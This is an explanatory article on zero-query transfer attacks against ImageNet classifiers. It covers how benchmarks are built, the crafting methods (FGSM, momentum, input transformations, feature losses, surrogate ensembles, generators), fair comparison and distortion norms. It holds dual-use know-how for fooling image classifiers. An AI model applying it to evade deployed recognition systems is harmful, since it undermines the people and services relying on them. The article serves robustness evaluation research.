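# Testing adversarially trained ImageNet models with transferred attacks: how zero-query benchmarks are built and read

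## What a zero-query transfer test measures

A zero-query transfer test measures how often an image classifier mislabels pictures that an attacker has slightly altered, using other classifiers to work out the changes. The attacker has no access to the classifier under test. If it still mislabels the pictures, the alterations have *transferred*. Researchers run these tests on ordinary models and on models trained to resist such alterations.

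Most of the classifiers in these tests were trained on ImageNet, the photograph collection used in a yearly recognition contest that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest. The 2012 edition became the standard one. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) lists 1,000 classes, 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images, and 100,000 test images for it. A classifier gives each class a score and answers with the highest-scoring class. Top-1 error is the share of images for which that answer is wrong. Because the organisers withhold the test labels, researchers mostly measure error on the validation images, and many transfer tests take their starting images from the same set.

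### The attacker's problem

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, and on purpose, so that a classifier labels it wrongly while a person would not. To a classifier, a typical ImageNet picture is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Call that list $x$, its true label $y$ and the classifier $f$. The loss $L(f(x), y)$ is a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the true label. Training lowers the loss by changing the model's parameters. An attack leaves the parameters alone and raises the loss by changing the picture:

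$$\max_{x'} \; L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The constraint keeps the altered image $x'$ within a "norm ball" around the original. Under the max norm used here, no colour value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the distortion budget. With a budget of 4/255, each value can change by at most 4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, but a crude approximation works surprisingly well. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The gradient of the loss with respect to the image tells the attacker, for every colour value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. FGSM throws away the sizes, keeps the signs, and spends the whole budget in one move:

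$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses linear arithmetic to explain why such a small change does so much damage. If a model multiplies $n$ inputs by weights of average size $m$ and sums the results, then changing every input by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$. Although $\epsilon$ is small and fixed, $n$ is about 150,000 for a standard ImageNet input, so the total shift is large.

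Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, split the single move into many small ones. After each step their method recomputes the gradient and clips the result back into the permitted range:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\big)\big\}$$

This is iterated FGSM (I-FGSM). Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure, but it starts from a random point inside the ball.

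FGSM and I-FGSM can change the same pixel differently. Suppose a pixel has values of red 120, green 64 and blue 254, the budget is 4/255, and the gradient is +0.03 for red, −0.0002 for green and +0.5 for blue. FGSM moves each value by the full 4, regardless of the gradient's size. Red becomes 124 and green becomes 60. Blue would become 258, but clipping limits it to 255, the maximum value. I-FGSM with a step of 1 first produces 121, 63 and 255, then recomputes the gradient. Kurakin and colleagues' rule of thumb gives five steps for a budget of 4. Green reaches 60 on the fourth step, and clipping keeps it there on the fifth. Suppose red's gradient turns negative after two steps because the rest of the image has changed. Red then goes through 121, 122, 121, 120 and 119. The pixel ends at 119, 60, 255 with I-FGSM, compared with 124, 60, 255 with FGSM.

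That ability to change course makes I-FGSM much stronger than FGSM on the model that supplies the gradients, but I-FGSM can be the weaker attack on other models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, crafted images on a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, at 16/255. On that same ResNet-50, FGSM caused errors on 49.2% of the images and I-FGSM on 99.6%. On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, FGSM caused errors on 11.9% and I-FGSM on only 7.5%. The extra steps had mostly exploited features specific to that ResNet-50. Much of the later work on transfer tries to fix this, for example by adding momentum to the steps or randomly resizing the image between them.

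### What the attacker may see

A white-box attacker has the victim model's parameters and can compute its gradients, so they can run FGSM and I-FGSM directly on the victim. A query attacker lacks the parameters but can submit images, observe the scores or only the winning label, and adjust the images accordingly. A zero-query transfer attacker sees neither the parameters nor the outputs, so they craft the images on their own surrogate models and hand over the finished files. In *DAmageNet*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) called their collection of altered ImageNet images "essentially zero-query" because they had made the images independently of the networks they attacked.

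A zero-query attacker is still usually assumed to have some knowledge of the victim model. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual assumption that the attacker does not know the victim's architecture, parameters or image preprocessing, but does have its training data, or at least a surrogate model trained on the same data. In an ImageNet test, the surrogate and the victim have normally been trained on the same 1.3 million images with the same 1,000 labels. An attacker targeting a company's private classifier may have neither the training data nor such a surrogate.

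The defence that these tests most often examine is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define it as the search for parameters $\theta$ that keep the loss low even on the worst permitted alteration $\delta$ of each training image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

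The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem described above, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the inner attack produces. The inner attack can take anywhere from one gradient step to many, so models labelled "adversarially trained" vary widely in robustness.

Mądry and colleagues treated transferred attacks as an easier test for an adversarially trained model than white-box attacks. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks they tried and 64% against transferred ones. A model that does well on transferred images may therefore still have many adversarial examples that an attacker with access to its gradients could find.

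### How researchers found transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and, in the same paper, tested whether images crafted on one network also fooled others. In one experiment, they split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained networks of the same design on each. Transfer between these networks depended heavily on the size of the alterations. At an average size of 0.062, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, images crafted on a network from one half caused only 5.9% errors on its counterpart from the other, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the alterations to 0.1, the error rose to 43%, while noise of that size still caused only 2.7%.

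A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues ran what is probably the earliest transfer test on an adversarially trained model. They again used MNIST digits, and they trained the model against FGSM. A standard network mislabelled 89.4% of the FGSM images crafted on it. The adversarially trained network mislabelled 17.9% of the images crafted on itself and 19.6% of those crafted on the standard network, so the transferred images were, if anything, slightly harder for it.

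Transfer attacks moved from laboratory networks to other people's systems in 2016. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a network hosted online by the company MetaMind, without access to its internals. They sent it synthetic images, recorded the labels it returned, trained a surrogate on those labels, and crafted adversarial examples on the surrogate. MetaMind's network mislabelled 84.24% of them. A few months later, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, reported misclassification rates of 96.19% for a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% for one hosted by Google, after 800 queries to each. They also found transfer between quite different kinds of model. For example, a decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the images crafted on a logistic regression. The attacks on hosted models are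 often cited as transfer attacks, and they are, but they are not zero-query because the surrogates were trained on labels obtained by querying the target models.

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested transferred attacks on ImageNet without querying the victim model. They took 100 validation images that all five of their networks labelled correctly, crafted altered versions on one network, and tested them on the other four. Those networks still labelled between 5% and 39% of the images correctly, depending on the pair. When the researchers crafted images on four networks at once and tested them on the fifth, its accuracy was at most 6%, whichever network they held out. They also sent images to Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model and training data they did not know and which had played no part in building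 the surrogate networks. They submitted 100 images crafted on four networks to produce a chosen wrong label, and judged that 76 of them received labels unrelated to the picture.

All five of those networks were standard models, and the images were heavily distorted. The root mean squared error (RMSE), roughly the typical change to a colour value, was about 23 for the images made on one network. For those made on four networks, it was about 17 when any wrong label would do, and about 31 for the 100 images sent to Clarifai.com that were aimed at a chosen label. Most of these images would exceed 16/255, the loosest budget in common use today, because that budget limits the change to each colour value, and therefore the RMSE, to 16.

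### The test as a pipeline

Benchmarks today still follow the outline of Liu and colleagues' experiment. They have six steps, each requiring a decision that can change the final figure.

1. Pick the images. The builder has to decide whether to keep pictures that some victims already get wrong. Liu and colleagues threw them out, and so did Li and colleagues, whose 5,000 images are ones that all their victims label correctly. Kurakin and colleagues kept all 50,000 validation images, so the mistakes their classifier made anyway are part of its score under attack.

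2. Craft on surrogates. Here the choice of surrogate can matter more than the choice of attack. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, ran plain PGD at 16/255 against standard victims. Images from a standard ResNet-50 succeeded 6.2% of the time on average. Images from an adversarially trained Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, succeeded 78.5% of the time.

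3. Cap the distortion. The decision is the number in front of "/255". In the same experiments the most transferable of seven attacks from the standard ResNet-50 averaged 71.9% at 16/255 and 14.3% at 4/255. A headline rate without its budget is close to meaningless.

4. Save the files. This step turns an experiment into a benchmark that other people can download, and the decision is the file format. Attack code usually works with fractions, while an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a change of 6.4 becomes a change of 6. That loss is small, and with a whole-number budget rounding cannot break the cap. JPEG compression is riskier. It discards fine detail, which is where much of the alteration sits, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues list it among the *defences* against adversarial examples. It can also push some colour values past the cap. Kurakin and colleagues saved their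 images as PNG, which loses nothing further.

5. Show the images to held-out victims, meaning models that played no part in the crafting or tuning. The builder has to enforce this. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) strikes every surrogate from the victim list, on the grounds that attacking a surrogate is a white-box attack. Leaving one in has a visible effect. The average that Wang, Ge and colleagues print for I-FGSM is 27.7% over thirteen models and defences, and one of the thirteen is the ResNet-50 that supplied the gradients. Without it the average is 21.7%. The victim's usual resizing and cropping matters too, though less: restoring it raised average accuracy under attack from 86.16% to 87.79% in Li and colleagues' test.

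6. Count errors. Wang, Ge and colleagues count an attack as successful when the victim's label for the altered image is wrong. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, count it when the label differs from the one the victim gave the unaltered image. Imagine a victim that gets 250 of 1,000 unaltered images wrong. After the attack it gets the same 250 wrong, 30 of them with a new wrong label, plus another 20 that it used to get right. The first definition gives a success rate of 27%, the second 5%.

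## How transferable images are crafted on surrogates

Wang, Ge and colleagues used I-FGSM to craft images on a ResNet-50. The images nearly always fooled that network but seldom fooled a vision transformer. Error rates for other convolutional networks fell in between, at 36.5% for a VGG-16 and 17.7% for an Inception-v3.

Researchers usually attribute poor transfer to overfitting. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares crafting an image on one surrogate to training a model on one dataset. The image's colour values correspond to the model's parameters, the surrogate to the training data, and the victims to the unseen test images. An image that relies on a quirk of one ResNet-50 is then like a model that has memorised its training examples. Researchers have therefore borrowed many of their remedies from ordinary training, including momentum,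 data augmentation and early stopping.

### Steadying the gradient

MI-FGSM adds momentum to I-FGSM. It keeps a running total $g$ of past gradients and follows the sign of that total, where I-FGSM follows the sign of the latest gradient alone:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}$$

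The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the old total carries over to each step. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts all steps on the same scale, so one very large gradient cannot dominate the total.

Take the red value from the earlier example, which starts at 120 with a budget of 4 and a step of 1. I-FGSM moved it up twice and then, when the gradient turned negative, down three times to 119. Suppose the rescaled gradients are +3, +3, −1, −1 and −1 in arbitrary units, and $\mu$ is 1. The running total is then 3, 6, 5, 4 and 3. It never turns negative, so red reaches the budget's upper limit of 124 at the fourth step and stays there. The hope is that other models share the strong early signal and that the weak reversals are specific to the surrogate.

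Momentum roughly doubled the error rate on the vision transformer, from 7.5% to 14.5%, but it doesn't eliminate the overfitting. Zhao and colleagues found that the success rate of momentum attacks levelled off within ten steps, and that further steps sometimes made the images transfer worse.

A gradient taken at a single point can also mislead if the surrogate's loss surface is jagged. Variance tuning therefore samples points $x'$ around the current image and measures how their average gradient differs from the gradient at the image itself:

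$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\nabla L(f(x'), y)\big] - \nabla L(f(x), y)$$

The attack adds $V$ to the current gradient before the momentum update. In the form that Wang, Ge and colleagues give, the current gradient simply cancels:

$$\nabla L(f(x_t), y) + V(x_t) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\nabla L(f(x'), y)\big]$$

The attack follows the average gradient of the neighbourhood, although it is described in terms of variance. With momentum, it raised the transformer's error rate to 31.9%.

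A common explanation is that this helps by finding images in flatter regions of the surrogate's loss surface. If the victim's loss surface is roughly a shifted copy of the surrogate's, an image on a narrow peak of the surrogate's surface may land in a valley of the victim's, while an image on a broad plateau probably still has a high loss. Some newer attacks search for plateaus explicitly. One of them, MEF, samples points near the image where the loss is lowest and tries to raise the loss there too. It reached 68.4% on the same transformer.

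### Transforming the picture between steps

The attacker can also compute each gradient on a randomly transformed copy $T(x_t)$ of the image:

$$g_t = \nabla_x L\big(f(T(x_t)), y\big)$$

In the diverse-inputs attack (DI), $T$ resizes the picture at random and pads it back to a fixed size. Other attacks shift the picture, scale its colour values, or mix in a faint picture of another class. The attacker applies the transformation only when computing the gradient, so the saved image keeps its normal size and position. Because the gradients are computed at random sizes and positions, the attack tends towards alterations that still work when the picture is resized or moved, rather than ones that need every pixel exactly in place. DI with momentum made the transformer misclassify 27.5% of the images.

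Zhao and colleagues used DI to show that comparing attacks can easily mislead when they use different numbers of image copies per step. They crafted images on an Inception-v3 with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and counted how many a ResNet-50 mislabelled. Variance tuning, which averaged gradients over 20 noisy copies per step, succeeded on 68.62%. DI with one copy per step succeeded on 65.38%, so the newer method looked better. With 20 copies per step, DI succeeded on 76.46%.

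They attribute DI's lead to the variety of its inputs, which they measured by how far each transformation moves the score of the surrogate's top class. Resizing moved it by 0.23, shifting by 0.0017 and small random noise by 0.000091. The explanation fits those three but is harder to square with Admix, the mixing attack, which moved the score by −0.035, a larger change than shifting produced, yet transferred worst of the five they tried. They answer that a transformation has to preserve the label, and that mixing in another picture weakens it.

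### Losses on internal features

The attacks so far try to raise the classification loss. Feature attacks try instead to change what the surrogate computes partway through. If $f_l(x)$ is the output of internal layer $l$, the basic version is

$$\max_{x'} \; d\big(f_l(x'), f_l(x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $d$ measures distance. The argument is that networks with different final layers still learn similar intermediate features, so damage done there should carry over. The attack behind DAmageNet pursues a related aim with a loss on the classifier's attention heat map.

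*Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* describes a two-stage attack, usually called ILA. The first stage alters an image with an existing attack, which supplies a direction known to cause errors. The second stage enlarges the alteration's effect along that direction at one chosen layer of the surrogate. The attacker can choose the layer without knowing anything about the victim model.

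In Zhao and colleagues' tests on a ResNet-50 surrogate, targeting a middle layer always worked best. Early layers mostly capture colour and texture, and the last one is too specific to the model. Keeping the classification loss also helps. An attack that used only a plain feature distance fooled a DenseNet-121 on 61.8% of the images, compared with 79.6% for ordinary PGD and 94.5% for ILA.

### Changing the surrogate

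A ResNet is a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction $F$ to its input $z$ and passes on $z + F(z)$. When the attacker works backwards through a block to compute the gradient, the block contributes a factor of $1 + F'(z)$. The 1 comes from the skip connection, which carries the input past the block's layers unchanged. The skip gradient method (SGM) shrinks the other term:

$$1 + \gamma F'(z), \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

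Only the backward calculation changes, so the surrogate's outputs stay the same. More of the gradient flows through the skip connections, where there is less layer-by-layer detail to overfit. A related method, LinBP, passes gradients straight through the ReLU units, which would normally block some of them.

Other attackers retrain the surrogate. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, stopped training early. On CIFAR-10, I-FGSM images from a fully trained ResNet-18 reduced a separately trained ResNet-18 to 22.40% accuracy, while those from an undertrained ResNet-18 reduced it to 2.20%. The perturbation budget was 0.05 of the pixel range, or about 13/255. On ImageNet, the gain varied with the surrogate. Undertraining a DenseNet-121 surrogate cut a ResNet-18 victim's accuracy under a momentum attack from 17.08% to 5.31%, but undertraining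 a MobileNetV2 surrogate made almost no difference.

A surrogate can evidently work well even if it classifies poorly. Zhao and colleagues' IAA attack smooths a ResNet-50's activation functions and rescales its blocks. They report that the modified network labelled only 34.9% of the clean test images correctly, against 100% for the original, but images altered using it fooled a DenseNet-121 99.5% of the time.

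Bayesian fine-tuning goes after the same overfitting by making the surrogate's parameters uncertain. A short extra round of training yields a distribution $p(\theta)$ over plausible parameter settings, and the attack raises the average loss over models drawn from it:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta)}\big[L(f_\theta(x'), y)\big]$$

A quirk of one parameter setting then has little effect. Fine-tuning can also make the surrogate more robust, as in the adversarially trained surrogates of RFA and the related method DRA.

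Ensembles apply the same idea to separately trained models. The attacker combines the scores $z_k$ of several surrogates with weights $w_k$ and attacks the combination:

$$\max_{x'} \; L\Big(\sum_k w_k\, z_k(x'), \; y\Big)$$

In the 2026 comparison by Wang, Ge and colleagues, MI-FGSM images crafted on the ResNet-50 alone caused errors 22.8% of the time on average across four transformer victims. Attacking four convolutional networks at once, with equal weights, raised that to 54.4%. Four adaptive methods averaged 39.7%, 54.1%, 54.2% and 55.3% on the same victims, which barely supports the review's conclusion that equal weights are "suboptimal" and that these methods outperform them. Only sampling from a Bayesian posterior clearly beat equal weights, at 71.0%.

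Adding more surrogates is a more dependable improvement. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that attack success rises along a regular curve as the ensemble grows, across different victim models. With only a few surrogates, though, the result depends heavily on which ones the attacker picks.

Every extra surrogate increases the time and memory an attack needs. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) proposes using only some of the ensemble at each step and changing the selection as the attack proceeds. A momentum attack on four surrogates averaged 45.2% success over eight victim models, half of them defended, and took 5.4 minutes and 18.4 GB of memory. Using two of the four at a time averaged 44.4% and took 3.1 minutes and 11.2 GB.

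### Trained generators

All the methods above optimise each image separately. A generator $G$ is a second network that learns to produce the alterations itself. During training, the surrogate stays fixed and the generator's parameters change until its outputs make the surrogate fail. After that, an attack takes one pass through the network and a clip:

$$x' = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{G(x)\}$$

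A generator has to learn alterations that work across a whole training set, so it is less able to exploit the quirks of a single image. With perturbations of up to 16/255, Zhao and colleagues found generators among the strongest attacks they tested. GAPF, a generator trained with a feature loss, fooled a vision transformer on 72.5% of the images, compared with 36.9% for DI and 21.2% for PGD.

### What survives when attackers combine methods

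Most of these results compare a new idea with I-FGSM, PGD or plain momentum. But attackers can combine ideas, and Li and colleagues built their benchmark, TA-Bench, partly to see which ones still help in combination. They used ten models in turn as the surrogate: five convolutional networks, four vision transformers and MLP-Mixer. Each attack ran for 100 steps of 1/255 within a perturbation limit of 8/255, and the other nine models served as victims. The score is the victims' average accuracy, which is 100% on the unaltered images, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

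I-FGSM lowered average accuracy only to 91.58%, and adding momentum lowered it only to 87.64%. Li and colleagues then searched through combinations of augmentations and optimisers. The best one added uniform noise, dropped a random half of the alteration's patches, resized and padded the picture, shifted it by up to three pixels, and used one-step look-ahead momentum. This combination lowered average accuracy to 42.42%. It used one transformed copy per step, so the improvement did not come from averaging over more gradients.

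Adding colour scaling or mixing as well weakened the attack, raising accuracy back to about 43% and 44%, possibly because the surrogate's inputs no longer resembled normal photographs. With augmentation, the form of momentum also made almost no difference. The three versions tested gave results within 0.04 percentage points of each other, although Zhao and colleagues had found clear differences between the same three without augmentation.

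The combination also changed which surrogates were worth using:

| Surrogate | I-FGSM, nine victims | Combined attack, nine victims | Combined attack, 15 new victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.8% | 35.7% | 52.4% |
| VGG-19 | 91.2% | 48.3% | 57.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 93.7% | 58.6% | 69.7% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 95.5% | 53.0% | 55.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.3% | 33.6% | 42.5% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 90.3% | 32.7% | 42.1% |
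| DeiT-B (transformer) | 90.3% | 36.6% | 48.9% |
| BEiT-B (transformer) | 89.6% | 33.7% | 42.3% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 94.8% | 45.2% | 48.7% |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 94.4% | 46.6% | 67.4% |

*Average victim accuracy at 8/255 in Li and colleagues' tests.*

With I-FGSM alone, ResNet-50 was the best of the ten surrogates. The last column gives the cleanest comparison because it tests every surrogate against the same 15 victims. There, all four transformers beat ResNet-50, and the only convolutional network that does about as well as they do is ConvNeXt, whose design borrows from transformers. Architecture can't explain all of the differences, though, because ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share one architecture but were trained differently, and their results span almost seven points.

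Li and colleagues also tested variance tuning, IR and TAIG more strictly. These methods each compute many gradients per step (20 for variance tuning), and their inventors credit the results to some further idea. For each method, Li and colleagues built a baseline that used the same kind of augmentation, the same number of gradient computations, and nothing else. All three methods did worse than their baselines. This shouldn't be very surprising for variance tuning, since its formula reduces to an average over noisy copies.

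Adding other methods to the combined attack gave mixed results. NAA, a feature attack, had looked like the best gradient method when Li and colleagues built it on I-FGSM, where it lowered average accuracy from 91.58% to 72.65%. When they built it on the combined attack, accuracy was 42.60%, slightly higher than without NAA. FIA, another feature attack, weakened the combined attack, raising accuracy to 54.14%. LinBP's effect depended on the surrogate. With ConvNeXt-B as the surrogate, it lowered accuracy from 33.64% to 18.81%, one of the best results in the benchmark. With EfficientNetV2-M, it raised accuracy from 52.98% to 90.10%, which undid nearly all of the attack.

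Two methods worked better. SGM still improved the attack on the surrogates with skip connections, most of all on EfficientNetV2-M, where accuracy fell from 52.98% to 27.82%. Bayesian fine-tuning of the ResNet-50 lowered accuracy from 35.70% to 27.09%.

Generators did much worse here than in Zhao and colleagues' tests. With a ResNet-152 as the surrogate, GAPF left the victims with 52.91% accuracy, while the combined attack left them with 31.14%. The budget was half as large and the rival attack much stronger, and both differences probably contributed. GAPF's effect also varied widely between victims, cutting a ResNet-50's accuracy to 7.22% but leaving DeiT-B's at 86.12%.

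Some strong methods combine better than others. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) tried 98 pairings of 15 attacks. The best pairing averaged 78.5% success and combined an ensemble of separately trained models with SIA, which cuts the image into blocks and transforms each one differently. SIA did less well with surrogates sampled by fine-tuning, although fine-tuning was the strongest category on its own. They suspect that SIA's heavily scrambled images are too unlike the images the sampled models were trained on.

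### The 2026 ranking

Wang, Ge and colleagues have run the largest comparison, covering more than a hundred attacks. The table below averages their figures over the seven standard victims, excluding the ResNet-50 surrogate and the defended models. I-FGSM averages 19.6%.

| Where the method intervenes | Early method | Strong later method |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient and optimiser | MI-FGSM, 34.3% | MEF, 86.7% |
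| Input transformation | DI, 50.9% | OPS, 96.5% |
| Loss on internal features | ILA, 38.1% | BFA, 80.7% |
| Backpropagation | SGM, 47.2% | BPA, 72.6% |

*Average error rate on seven held-out standard victims at 16/255.*

Transfer attacks have improved, and OPS in particular leaves standard models with very little accuracy. It applies both random transformations and random perturbations to the image, and accumulates the gradients. Even the vision transformer that I-FGSM had rarely fooled mislabelled 90.6% of the OPS images.

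Many newer methods score lower than older ones, however. The review highlights AI-FGTM (31.5%) and AdaMSI-FGM (37.7%), which both came after variance tuning (54.6%). The comparison is too harsh on AdaMSI-FGM, because all attacks in the review use the same budget, step size and ten steps, but not the same number of gradient computations. Variance tuning with 20 samples computes about 200 gradients over ten steps, while MI-FGSM computes ten. AdaMSI-FGM does beat MI-FGSM, which is closer to it in computation. AI-FGTM scores lower than MI-FGSM, even though its formula also uses one gradient per step. MaskBlock, a later transformation attack that accumulates gradients over several masked copies, reaches only 39.9%, well behind DI.

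Admix beats DI in this review, 61.1% to 50.9%, but lost to it in Zhao and colleagues' tests, which gave both attacks the same number of copies. The results probably differ because, again, the review doesn't account for the number of copies.

### What a fair comparison has to match

Matching only the number of steps can make a comparison between attacks misleading. Momentum attacks level off within ten steps, but Zhao and colleagues found that attacks from other families were still improving at that point. Stopping at ten steps may have understated FIA, for example. At 16/255 with a ResNet-50 surrogate, FIA caused a vision transformer to misclassify 12.6% of images in the 2026 review, which stopped every attack at ten steps, and 61.8% in Zhao and colleagues' tests, which ran attacks until they converged. The images and implementations also differed, so the number of steps may not explain the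 whole gap. Zhao and colleagues recommend publishing the full curve of success against steps, which shows whether an attack stopped too soon or ran too long.

Comparisons between attacks should also match the amount of computation. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, propose comparing attacks at equal running time, because a real attacker wants the most success within a given time. In their tests, some attacks with faster steps completed more of them and achieved higher success rates. Running time depends on the hardware and the code, so a count of gradient computations is easier to compare across papers. Wang, Ge and colleagues list the amount of computation among the issues that the field has neglected, and ask authors to report it.

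An attacker with no access to the victim cannot tune an attack on it, but this restriction is harder to enforce. Li and colleagues set their methods' parameters on 500 images that they kept out of the test. However, they chose the combined attack and tuned the other methods on the same ten models that served as victims, so the results on the 15 new victims matter. The combined attack left an average accuracy of 52.65% on the new victims, compared with 42.42% on the original ten. Some of that difference must come from the new victims themselves, which include several much larger models.

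The base optimiser belongs on the list too, as the disappearance of NAA's lead shows. If a method is tested only on top of I-FGSM, its gain may be one that a simple random resize would also have produced. Wang, Ge and colleagues add that it makes little sense to rank attacks from different families against each other, since an attacker can use both. They recommend comparing methods within a family and then checking how well they combine.

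They also point out that two papers reporting attacks on "ResNet-50" may have used different networks, because the software library torchvision now distributes newer ResNet parameters, trained with stronger augmentation and somewhat more robust than the old ones. A shared budget also doesn't guarantee equal distortion. One attack may change nearly every colour value by the full 16 allowed, while another makes much smaller changes and has a lower RMSE.

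## How distortion is limited so that attacks can be compared

Let $\delta = x' - x$ be the list of changes that an attack makes to a picture, with one entry for each of its $N$ colour values. Researchers boil this list down to one of three numbers:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \mathrm{RMSE} = \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{N}}$$

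The max norm is the largest change to any single colour value, and the distortion budget caps it. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so every change adds to it. Dividing it by $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of colour values, gives the RMSE, which is a typical change per colour value. Papers mostly report the Euclidean norm on a colour scale from 0 to 1 and the RMSE on a scale from 0 to 255.

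A cap on the largest change to any colour value also caps the RMSE, but it doesn't set a minimum. Under a budget of 16/255, an attacker may change one value by 16 and leave the other 150,527 alone, for an RMSE of 0.04, or change every value by 16, for an RMSE of 16. Both alterations have the same max norm, but the Euclidean norm of the second is 388 times that of the first.

The 388 is $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, and it also converts one measure into the other for a 224 × 224 colour image:

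$$\|\delta\|_2 \;(\text{0 to 1 scale}) = \frac{388}{255} \times \mathrm{RMSE} \approx 1.52 \times \mathrm{RMSE}$$

On a 224 × 224 image, a change of 4/255 everywhere has an RMSE of 4 and an L2 length of about 6.1, and a change of 16/255 everywhere has a length of about 24.3. DAmageNet's average RMSE of 7.23 corresponds to a length of about 11.0. For the same RMSE, the length is greater on larger images. On the 299 × 299 inputs that Inception-v3 takes, a change of 4/255 everywhere still has an RMSE of 4, but its length is 8.1.

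### The budgets in use

| Limit | Largest change to one value | Largest possible RMSE | Largest possible length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4 | 4 | 6.1 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 8 | 12.2 |
| 16/255 | 16 | 16 | 24.3 |
| Euclidean norm 5 | 255 | 3.3 | 5 |

*Limits for a 224 × 224 colour image. Lengths are on the 0 to 1 scale, the other columns on the 0 to 255 scale.*

Work on transferred attacks usually uses a budget of 16/255, as Zhao and colleagues and Wang, Ge and colleagues do for their main results. Li and colleagues chose 8/255, and a Euclidean norm of 5 for a second set of tests, to keep the changes almost imperceptible. Defences are often tested under tighter limits. PubDef, a model trained specifically to resist transferred attacks, was tested by its designers at 4/255. Zhao and colleagues attacked it at 16/255, and they warn that their results for it cannot be compared with the original ones.

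The three caps are nested, so 8/255 permits any picture that 4/255 permits. The Euclidean limit of 5 doesn't fit into that order. It would let an attacker switch 25 colour values from 0 to 255, which no cap in the table allows, but it forbids changing every colour value by 4, which even the tightest cap allows. A success rate at a Euclidean norm of 5 therefore has no equivalent at 4/255 or 8/255. Success rates can't be converted between the nested caps either, because success falls at very different speeds for different attacks and victims as the cap tightens.

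### What happens when the total change is held equal

In *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) asked whether differences between changes that stay under the same cap affect transfer. They compared seven optimisers (rules for turning gradients into changes to the picture): plain gradient descent, two forms of momentum, three methods that adjust the step separately for each colour value (Adam and two relatives), and M-SVAG, a momentum method that adapts to the variance of the gradients. They crafted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet validation pictures using a VGG16, a ResNet-50, an Inception-v3 and a DenseNet-121, with all changes capped at 16/255. They scored each optimiser by the average error rate of nine victim models, three of them adversarially trained.

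In the first experiment, each attack stopped when the surrogate's loss reached a fixed value. The optimisers that had changed the image most by then, as measured by RMSE, also tended to transfer best. The Adam family ranked highest on both measures and the two momentum methods ranked lowest. The one exception was M-SVAG, which transferred better than plain gradient descent despite a somewhat smaller RMSE.

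That is only a correlation, so they next added a reward for distance to the loss:

$$L'(f(x'), y) = L(f(x'), y) + \gamma \, \|x' - x\|_2$$

They again stopped at the same value of the ordinary loss $L$. The images now had a larger RMSE, and transfer improved for every optimiser on every surrogate.

In the third experiment, each attack stopped when its RMSE reached 15. With this limit, almost all the optimisers produced about the same error rate for any one surrogate.

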